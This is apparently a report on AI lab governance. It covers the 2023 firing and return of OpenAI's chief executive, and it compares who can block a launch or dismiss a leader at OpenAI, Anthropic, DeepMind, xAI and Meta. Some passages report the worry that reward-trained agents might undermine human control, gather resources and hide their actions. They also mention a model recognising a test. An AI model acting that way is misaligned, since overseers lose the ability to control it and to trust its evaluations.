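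### Altman's answers and the lawyers' review

In an interview soon after his return, Altman avoided explaining why the board had fired him, as PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* pointed out. He was more direct at the trial, where he said that he believed he was honest and trustworthy, that he hadn't tried to deceive the board, and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to California Insider.

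Misunderstanding could reasonably explain why the board wasn't told about ChatGPT beforehand, since a modest research release might not have seemed worth a board paper. It is a weaker explanation for the safety approvals, because whether a panel has approved a feature is a matter of fact. Altman might have been careless or badly informed rather than dishonest, but this would have made little difference to a director trying to decide on a launch.

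As part of the deal for his return, Altman agreed to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

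The lawyers' conclusion is compatible with the directors having made a sensible choice, because a board may be free to dismiss a chief executive whom it has no duty to dismiss. OpenAI never published a written report. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley complained that the company also hadn't shared one internally or explained how the lawyers reached their view. Altman later recalled that directors who joined afterwards had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this to The New Yorker.

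Outsiders therefore can't check whether the lawyers looked at the safety approvals or whom they believed. The finding about pace is still useful because the directors who lost their seats have mostly given the same explanation. Both sides say trust broke down but disagree about whose fault it was.

### Q* and the staff letter

A more dramatic explanation appeared within a week of the firing. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The project, called Q*, had produced a model that could solve some maths problems at the level of a schoolchild when given vast computing power. This excited researchers because a maths problem has one right answer, so a model that reliably finds it may be reasoning rather than imitating text.

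If the story were right that a staff warning about an AI breakthrough led to Altman's dismissal, it would be the clearest case of rapid progress bringing down a chief executive. The day before he was dismissed, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room when researchers pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, suggested that he may have meant Q*.

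Reuters was more careful than many of those who repeated its report. It relied on two anonymous people, never saw the letter, got no reply from the researchers who wrote it, and couldn't verify what Q* could do. Its sources described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances. One source said Murati had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff, while an OpenAI spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. Hetzner's article drew on the Reuters report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

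The dates don't fit Q* as the main cause. Sutskever had been thinking of removing Altman since about November 2022, and Altman said in his summit speech that the latest discovery had come in "the last couple weeks". A discovery that recent could have affected when the directors acted, but the dispute had begun about a year earlier.

If Q* had been decisive, the directors would also have had a strong reason to mention it. In November 2023 they needed to persuade angry staff and a puzzled public, and an alarming discovery would have been far more persuasive than a vague remark about candour. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as chief executive that weekend, denied that a specific disagreement about safety led to the firing. In her testimony Toner described "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause" and listed concerns about honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

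The silence at the trial about a dangerous discovery is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because the judge had put existential risk outside the scope of the case and lawyers had little reason to ask. Confidentiality may also have kept the directors quiet in 2023. But Toner has since discussed the firing at length in public, and the examples she gave in 2024 were about what Altman told the board, not about a breakthrough.

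A project called Q* probably existed, and the letter may have existed too, but neither is likely to have caused the firing. The Reuters report also mentioned a more ordinary grievance that deserves more attention than it got, the worry that OpenAI was selling advances before it understood their consequences. That complaint is about the speed of commercial releases rather than a single discovery.

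### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells this account from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, which draws on interviews with about 260 people.

In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had almost no warning. The board made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.

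By Saturday, investors were working to bring Altman back, in part because his firing had put a planned share sale at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead the sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman, but let the deadline for a deal pass. In an internal memo to staff, OpenAI denied a rumour that Altman had been fired for malfeasance, but did not explain why he had been fired.

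McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the firing "an evil coup". The board had no comparable account to give. Sutskever said that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about plans such as Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati wanted to rehire both men. The board replaced her with Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, after two other candidates reportedly declined. After the firing, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's chief executive refused to negotiate, and Sutskever testified that he hadn't been keen on the idea.

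On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there and that other OpenAI staff could follow. In an open letter, 745 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. D'Angelo stayed on a new interim board, joined by the economist Lawrence Summers and by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair. In a concession to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back. But Toner and McCauley left, and the board lost much of its interest in safety. The Mendocino Voice reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors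 lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

The board had the votes to dismiss the chief executive, and nobody overturned its decision by legal means. It gave way because the most valuable part of the company, its researchers, could leave. OpenAI needed them to build models, Microsoft's computers to run the models, and investors' money to pay for both. The bylaws gave the directors no control over any of these.

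Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign credible, because it gave them somewhere to go with the same leader and plenty of computing power. If they had left, the directors would have kept a nonprofit with few staff. The race argument applied here in a different form, because the same researchers would have continued the same work at a company over which the board had no authority.

The share sale gave employees a personal reason to sign. Take an engineer whose shares would fetch $1 million in the sale, and suppose the sale has a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returns and 10% if he doesn't. His return is then worth $800,000 to the engineer on average. Someone might give up that much to remove a dangerous leader, but would want to see evidence first, and the board had published none. (The figures are made up, and staff no doubt also signed out of loyalty or fear that their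 work would be wasted.)

Employees' expectations about their colleagues mattered as much as money. Anyone who thought everyone else was about to leave had good reason to leave too, whatever they thought of Altman, because there would soon be no company to stay at. Toner later said staff believed that either Altman would return on his own terms or OpenAI would be destroyed, and that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The 745 signatures are therefore good evidence of what staff expected to happen, but much weaker evidence that they thought the board was wrong about Altman's honesty.

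The conduct of the two most important signatories supports this. Sutskever said he signed to save the company from destruction, and at the trial he stood by his criticism of Altman. Murati testified that Altman sowed chaos among executives, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a better justification for his dismissal. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

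Altman gave a more flattering explanation in November 2026, when an interviewer asked what he had done right to earn such support. He credited OpenAI's success in bringing together people who shared a mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Many employees surely cared about the mission, but the board's legal duty was to that same mission, so a shared mission doesn't explain why nearly all the employees sided with him.

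Toner thinks Murati could have changed the result. She said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the wind. If Murati had told staff on Friday what she had already told the directors, at least some staff might have hesitated. Nobody can know whether enough of them would have hesitated for OpenAI to keep running. But the possibility suggests that the board lost partly because it prepared poorly, and not only because its position was hopeless.

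The directors had been discussing the dismissal for weeks without a leak. In that time they could have asked the executives who had complained to them whether they would speak openly, written an explanation and had a lawyer check it, lined up a chief executive who would stay, and arranged to warn Microsoft an hour or two earlier. They did little of this. Toner said that one of the company's lawyers had tried to intimidate her after the vote (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The board would have been in a stronger position with independent counsel and a prepared reply.

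### What speed contributed

Some of these events might have happened at any company, but others seem more likely at one whose products and value were growing very quickly.

| Event | How fast progress may have contributed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The board learns of ChatGPT on Twitter | OpenAI couldn't predict that a small release would become so popular | Altman didn't think the board needed to know |
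| Altman allegedly misstates safety approvals | Reviews get in the way of a launch | Dishonesty or carelessness |
| Altman doesn't disclose the startup fund | No clear link | Conflict of interest |
| Altman allegedly tries to remove Toner | Her paper praised a competitor for delaying a release | Struggle for control of the board |
| The board dismisses Altman without a full explanation | No clear link, since the board chose the date | Secrecy, inexperience and fear that he would strike first |
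| Staff and investors force his return | Growth had made the shares very valuable and the staff hard to replace | Loyalty, Microsoft's offer and the board's silence |

Distrust of Altman explains more of the decision to fire him than the speed of AI progress does. Some complaints about him predate the AI boom. Toner said that managers at Loopt, a start-up Altman ran years earlier, had accused him of "deceptive and chaotic behavior". 中国企业家杂志, citing Hao's book, reports that in 2019 some of the staff around Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, thought Microsoft had obtained wider access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them. If these accounts are accurate, Altman behaved in much the same way when AI was advancing more slowly, which favours personality as an explanation. However, the accounts come mostly from people who fell out with him, and OpenAI was already under pressure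 to raise large sums in 2019.

Faster progress made the same behaviour more dangerous. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. A director may tolerate an evasive chief executive at a small research organisation but reasonably refuse to when the next model could cause serious harm. On this reading, the directors were responding to expected progress in AI, even though no particular model prompted the vote.

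High stakes may also make people less willing to trust each other. When Altman was asked in the November 2026 interview why OpenAI's founders and executives had left to start competitors, he said that people in the field "only trust themselves" to build AI because so much depends on it. The same belief could lead a chief executive to see a questioning board as an obstacle, and a board to see a persuasive chief executive as a threat.

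Rapid progress most clearly affected the board's ability to enforce its decision. Sutskever took about a year to assemble his evidence. In that year ChatGPT became a worldwide success, Microsoft invested $10 billion, and employees came to hold shares they could sell for large sums. The evidence about Altman didn't go out of date as a model's test results would, but dismissing him became much harder. If the board had acted in late 2022, it would have faced fewer employees with less to lose, and investors with less reason to intervene.

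The directors delayed for a long time, which helped Altman, and then voted hastily, with no public case and no plan for the weekend. The slow computer firms that Eisenhardt studied also delayed and then rushed at the end. The board might have avoided both problems by checking every safety approval as it came up and raising each discrepancy with Altman at the time. It would then have had a written record to show staff, instead of a year's worth of untested grievances.

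### Toner and McCauley's case against self-government

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot govern themselves because internal rules can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments have to regulate them. They said self-governance had failed at OpenAI even though the company had tried harder than most, with a nonprofit in control and directors who had no duty to investors. As further evidence, they cited the unpublished review and the departure of safety experts after Altman's return.

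Taylor and Summers, who had joined the new board, replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account, citing the WilmerHale review's finding that the firing wasn't about safety or the pace of development. This answers only part of the argument, because even if the dispute was entirely about candour, the board had concluded that its chief executive wasn't candid, had the legal right to dismiss him, and still couldn't make the dismissal last a week. That is a problem for any company that relies on its board to stop a dangerous launch.

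A stronger objection is that one failure, by an inexperienced board that prepared badly, doesn't prove that every such board will fail. Directors with independent advisers, direct access to test results and a public explanation might hold out longer. The episode also didn't test a board's power to stop a single launch, which might be easier than removing a popular leader because staff are less likely to resign over a month's delay.

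Regulators would also face some of the board's difficulties. They depend on companies for information, and a company that misleads its own directors could mislead a government too. But staff can't remove a regulator, as they could the board, by threatening to join Microsoft, and a regulator can punish false statements with fines or prosecution. The same rules would bind competitors, so a firm that complied wouldn't simply lose its researchers to one that didn't have to.

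Toner hasn't changed her mind about the vote. Asked on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in November 2026 whether she would fire Altman again, she said "of course", and added that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae. She also said that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. Altman had made a similar point in court in May, when he said that OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, however good their intentions.

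Altman and Toner draw different conclusions. Altman wants several competing developers, so that no one company has too much power, while Toner wants different structures, with more people involved in the decisions. Competition limits what any one chief executive can do to the world, but it doesn't help a director find out whether a safety panel approved a model. In November 2023, competition made the board's job harder, because Microsoft, which had its own AI ambitions, was ready to hire everyone who disagreed with the board.

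## Who has held control since 2023: boards, trusts and founders' votes

In the week of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's customers and investors repeatedly asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in December 2023 that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought a similar dismissal was possible there.

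Both companies have since changed who can overrule whom, and their models have become far more capable. If a launch is due next week, it is useful to know how many people each change requires to agree before they can block the launch, and how soon they could do so.

### OpenAI's new board and its safety committee

Altman was back on OpenAI's board by March 2024, along with three new directors: a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony lawyer and the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. None was an AI safety researcher. In May the board set up the Safety and Security Committee and made Altman a member, so he would have helped review launches he had approved. He left the committee in September. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier.

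OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and its power over the business's directors. The restructuring could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object. Delaware's published terms gave the safety committee more power than OpenAI's own framework had. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when the model is below the threshold that would normally stop it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the business, but can observe its board meetings and receives the board's papers on safety.

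A committee that can halt a release by itself needs fewer votes than a full board, which makes a timely refusal more likely. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine report relaying TechCrunch, describes OpenAI's committee as having the last word on new models. But OpenAI's published process doesn't make a launch wait for the committee's approval, so the committee has to intervene to stop one.

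Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, worry about the opposite problem. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, summarises their paper on "mission guardians", people a company empowers to put its purpose ahead of its investors. Fried argues that OpenAI's guardians are no more constrained than the directors were in 2023, so a future board could again do something drastic. He doesn't expect the current directors to do so because, he says, Altman selected them.

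Fried overstates Altman's role, since Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board after Altman returned. But if Fried is even partly right, these directors offer the public little protection for the same reason that they pose little threat to investors. Fried also thinks that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The committee's veto would then depend on how the two attorneys general, who are elected, responded to a company that wanted to raise a great deal of money.

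The OpenAI Foundation has a financial conflict of its own. Its stake in OpenAI pays for its charitable work, so a long pause that lowered the company's value would also shrink the Foundation's budget. By contrast, the trustees who oversee Anthropic hold a share with no economic value.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten the people who made it. He was also an early trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and from 2024 he worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

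The terms with Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who weren't also directors of the business. In April, Kolter was the only such director. Christiano described his post as a seat on the nonprofit's board, so his appointment probably met the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration would lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said his decision neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices.

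His argument has two parts, the first of which is about speed. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano's own guess ranges from several months to several years. Once that happens, better methods produce more and better automated researchers, which find still better methods. He thinks that if this feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

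The second part is about the goals models learn. Developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and an agent trained this way might undermine human control, gather resources and hide what it has done to earn more reward. Christiano wrote that public evidence from recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. If a company built a superintelligent system without better alignment methods, he would expect people to permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die".

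He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If the world gets through the first year, these figures imply a risk of nearly 6% in each of the following two. He presented them as rough beliefs, not the output of a model, so the difference between 4% and 6% deserves little weight. The figures are still remarkable because he helps oversee the company building the technology.

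Christiano thinks that acceptable safety needs national and international coordination, but that one developer can do a lot alone, including slowing its own development "as necessary". So OpenAI's committee now has a member who has publicly said that slowing down may be necessary. He can probably make sense of a strange test result without waiting for a briefing. He also asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard they can apply to him. If he resigned in protest, OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss him as someone who didn't understand the models.

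He has one vote on the committee, however, and he still advises the government. Cadena 3 reports that his government work will exclude model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the few people with inside knowledge of OpenAI out of the government's testing of the company's models.

### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

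Anthropic created its trust in 2023 and phased in its powers as time passed and the company raised money. The lawyers who helped to design it, writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), called it a "modest experiment". It now works as follows:

1. The trustees choose new trustees. The trust has five places, and according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, trustees serve one-year terms.
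2. The trust owns Anthropic's only Class T share, which lets the trustees vote as a unit on directors. They can't sell the share.
3. With that share they elect three of the seven directors, and can remove them.
4. They also nominate a fourth director. The board's nominating committee has to consent before that person can join the board or leave it.
5. The directors then run the company's affairs by voting among themselves. The trustees can advise them but can't tell them how to vote.

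The fourth step comes from the Associated Press's account of the final arrangements, published by Boston 25 News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. A Reuters report on a September draft, published by The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, gave the trust four directors and did not mention that condition. Anthropic may have changed the terms, or the Reuters report may have omitted the condition. Thezvi, reading the October filing, also noticed that one of the trust's seats was "trickier" than the others.

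| Date | Directors the trust elects | Who elects the others |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1 of 5, due to rise to 3 | Shareholders |
| Early October 2026 | 4 of 7, with one of the four seats empty | Common shareholders elect 2 and preferred shareholders 1 |
| After the share sale of November 2026 | 3 of 7, plus a fourth if the nominating committee consents | The founders' company and other shareholders elect 3 |

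The nominating committee can block the trust's choice for the fourth, deciding seat, so its membership matters. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires a listed company to have independent directors on that committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's voting power. KSL reports that the company used it to appoint to the committee Daniela Amodei, a founder, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Boston 25 News expects the founders to control the committee.

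### The founders' company

Anthropic's seven co-founders vote through a company called Founder LLC. Its single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a majority of the founders normally decides how Founder LLC votes its share, though some decisions need more than a majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC generally splits the share's votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes.

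Dario Amodei doesn't control Anthropic the way Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Even with his sister's vote, he would need the votes of two more founders. If the founders split three to three with one abstaining, public investors could decide the result.

But Anthropic's seven founders rarely seem to split. They left OpenAI together and have stayed together for more than five years. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* warns of groupthink and says former employees found it hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk when they talked to colleagues. Closeness alone hasn't proved a good predictor of groupthink, so the founders' shared financial interest is a better reason for doubt. Each held shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but the rest would still be worth about $4 billion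 each.

The founders' special share starts to expire only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Expiry then takes another 450 days, making about a year and a half in total. Thezvi expects this to happen well after the runaway progress that Anthropic itself anticipates. Once the share expires, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow down any investor trying to replace most of the directors.

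### Who could dismiss Dario Amodei, and how soon

Suppose that in early 2027 a director learns that Anthropic's chief executive has misstated the result of a safety review, and wants to remove him before the next launch. Assume that all seven board seats are full and that a dismissal needs a simple majority of four votes. Some Anthropic board decisions need a larger majority, and if this were one of them, every route below would be harder.

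The trust chooses three of the seven directors. Shareholders, which in practice means the founders, choose another three, and under the September plan two of those are Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trust nominated the seventh director, and the nominating committee accepted the nomination.

| Who wants him out | What they need | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more directors | Their own votes | Days |
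| Only the trust's three directors | One more vote, from the seventh director or the third one whom shareholders elected | As long as it takes to persuade that person |
| The trustees, but not their directors | Three replacement directors, and then one more vote | Weeks at best, and probably months |
| Four of the founders | A shareholder vote to replace the directors they elect, and then at least one vote from the other side | Until shareholders next vote |
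| Public investors | More than their 49.9% of the votes, unless the founders are deadlocked | No limit |

The trustees can secure only three votes on their own. If they replaced every director they control with someone who wanted Amodei gone, they would still need the seventh director's vote, and they can't remove that director without the founders' consent. Under the arrangement in the Reuters report, four seats would have been enough. Because of the consent requirement, the trust needs an ally to force out a chief executive, which it could otherwise eventually do alone.

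Judging by past practice, the slow route could take months. Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. In those five months Anthropic finished training at least two new models. The trustees would surely move faster in an emergency, but they would have to find qualified people who had no conflicts of interest and were willing to enter a dispute, and those people would want to read the evidence before voting.

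The empty seat also affected ordinary decisions, because under the rules in force in October, Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a launch that summer and the other three had not, he would have had the deciding vote. Nobody has reported such a split. If the tie-break rule remained in force after the share sale, the founders would have more control with the seventh seat empty than with an independent director in it, and their nominating committee could keep it empty by refusing its consent.

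Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion from the filing. He told the Associated Press that if the trustees tried to remove directors, "they may not be able to remove a majority."

Delaying a launch takes the same four votes as dismissing the chief executive, but it is much easier to ask a doubtful colleague to vote for a delay. A worried tester or trustee probably most needs to reach the seventh director.

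### Who can overrule the trust

Others can take away the trust's powers, but outsiders don't know exactly how. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. The required majority rose over time. One reason, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, was the "increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful". The designers had foreseen that pressure to abandon the trust might grow as the models became more powerful.

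AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for never publicly showing that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out the rights of each class of share, didn't settle whether it could. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the trust agreement, which outsiders couldn't see.

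The same was true in October 2026. Loops found no clause in the current certificate that would let shareholders override the trust. The certificate allows Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust consents. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement. A second unpublished document, the voting agreement, might restrict how the trust chooses directors. Loops wanted Anthropic to publish both documents at once and thought it might do so as part of the share sale.

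Who can overrule the trust may also have changed. In June, Fried and Reiter wrote that a supermajority of investors could do so. Thezvi reads the October filing as giving that power to the founders and employees acting together. Employees receive a new class of share, Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These shares carry votes on special matters but have no economic value.

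If that reading is right, the change protects the trust from a group of investors who want faster growth. It also gives a formal vote to employees, the group that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees would only have to vote with the founders to get their way. Employees who have pledged a lot to charity may care more about safety than the average shareholder. They may also be the founders' longest-serving and most loyal colleagues, since people who joined early have the most stock to pledge.

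Fried approves of having a way to remove guardians because of what happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company a permanent right to sell the ice cream. Unilever later separated from its whole ice cream business.

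Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who wanted more safety lost influence over it. They expect Anthropic's trustees to back off before investors feel the need to remove them. Fried told Gioino that "the guardians have some power, but they can't go too far."

Fried knows that only three companies have tried this arrangement, and at Ben & Jerry's nobody was trying to stop a dangerous product. Still, his account of how trustees would behave is plausible. Founders and staff are unlikely to abolish the trust over a two-week delay, so trustees can safely support one. But a year without new models might well lead founders and staff to abolish it. The trust would then be weakest on the decisions for which Anthropic most needs an independent check.

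### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and then spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and made the combined unit responsible for the models in Google's products. DeepMind became more important to Google as AI advanced, and that made Google less willing to give it more independence.

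No outside trustee or separate board can block a launch at Google DeepMind. Google's management can block one quickly, and can afford to because of the profits from its search business. If management wants the launch, a DeepMind executive who objects can only argue or resign.

xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024, the year in which Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. xAI hadn't announced the change. It then merged with Musk's social network X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in 2026. SpaceX's own share sale concentrated power in Musk, as The Straits Times notes in comparing it with Anthropic's.

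xAI's loss of benefit status probably had little effect on any single decision, since Musk controlled the company before and after. But a director who wanted to delay a model could once have cited a legal duty to consider the public. At SpaceX, that director would also have to oversee rockets and satellites, and AI would be one of many items on the agenda.

Meta has changed least. Zuckerberg had majority control before the company built language models, and he still has it. His record shows how a founder with secure control responded when investors raised safety concerns. For years, activist shareholders tried to bring up children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

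### Protection from investors

The usual argument for structures like Anthropic's assumes that investors want speed and that founders or trustees will resist them. Gadinis illustrates this argument with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so far above the company's value that their duty to shareholders obliged them to sell. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest too. If a buyer who cared less about safety made a similar offer for Anthropic, its directors could refuse, and the founders' votes would make a hostile takeover very difficult.

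At Meta, though, shareholders pressed for safety and the founder resisted. Investors in an AI developer may have good reason to be cautious, since an accident could leave the company with enormous liabilities. Protecting the people in control from investors removes this pressure for caution as well as the pressure to hurry. Whether it helps depends on what those people want, and at Anthropic they are the seven people who decided to build frontier models.

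A public company has to tell investors more than a private one does. Gadinis thinks this could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's structure, because many people will ask questions and the company will want their trust. Quarterly figures are a poor way to judge a launch, but a misleading statement about safety can now bring lawsuits from shareholders who lose money, which gives executives another reason to make sure that what they say about a review is true.

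Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. She also doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about what benefits the public. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a Lawfare podcast episode from after the filing, host Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it was in stark tension with profit.

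One answer is to make the commitment hard to reverse and give responsibility for it to people who gain nothing from growth. The trustees gain nothing from growth, but the 2026 changes seem to have made the commitment harder for investors to reverse and easier for the founders.

### Experts and outsiders

Both the chair and the newest member of OpenAI's safety committee are machine-learning researchers, while Anthropic has mostly chosen distinguished people from other fields for its trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees in October: Stubbs; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

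The directors the trust elected before the share sale fit this description too. They are Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's new safety and risk committee. Drug companies can't sell a product until a regulator has seen the trial results, so Narasimhan should at least be used to waiting for evidence. But the committee has no AI researcher, so it has to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to explain an unclear result.

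An independent director may not need technical expertise to catch a lapse in procedure, as when Helen Toner asked for a safety panel's paperwork. Expertise matters more when the paperwork is in order but the result is hard to interpret, such as when a model passes a test it may have recognised as a test. A director with expertise can see the problem and ask for another experiment the same day, while one without it may need a week to understand the concern, and by then the model may be on sale.

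Experts may lack independence, because the field is small and most of them have worked for a developer. Christiano spent years at OpenAI and has now joined bodies that oversee both leading companies. Outsiders can lose their independence too. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason not to annoy its executives, and Anthropic could remove that reason by barring trustees from working for it for a few years after they step down.

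His departure left a vacancy that the trustees had not filled by 21 October. They could appoint someone who has spent a career testing AI models and has never worked for Anthropic. That person couldn't stop a launch either, but could tell the trust's directors which test results to ask for before they vote.

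## Secrecy towards staff and outside evaluators

Frontier developers limit what employees and outside evaluators know, though these are often the people best able to see what is wrong with a model. Like directors, they cannot ask for a test result until they learn that there is a model to test. Some of the developers' reasons for secrecy are good, and rapid progress makes secrecy more tempting because a competitor only weeks behind can use a stolen idea immediately.

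### Fewer people to spot a mistake

Suppose a model has a flaw, and each person who reads the test results has a 5% chance of noticing it. If *n* people read them independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Suppose also that each reader has a 0.2% chance of leaking something valuable, so the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. (Both percentages are made up.)

| People who see the results | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance of a leak |
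|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 18% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

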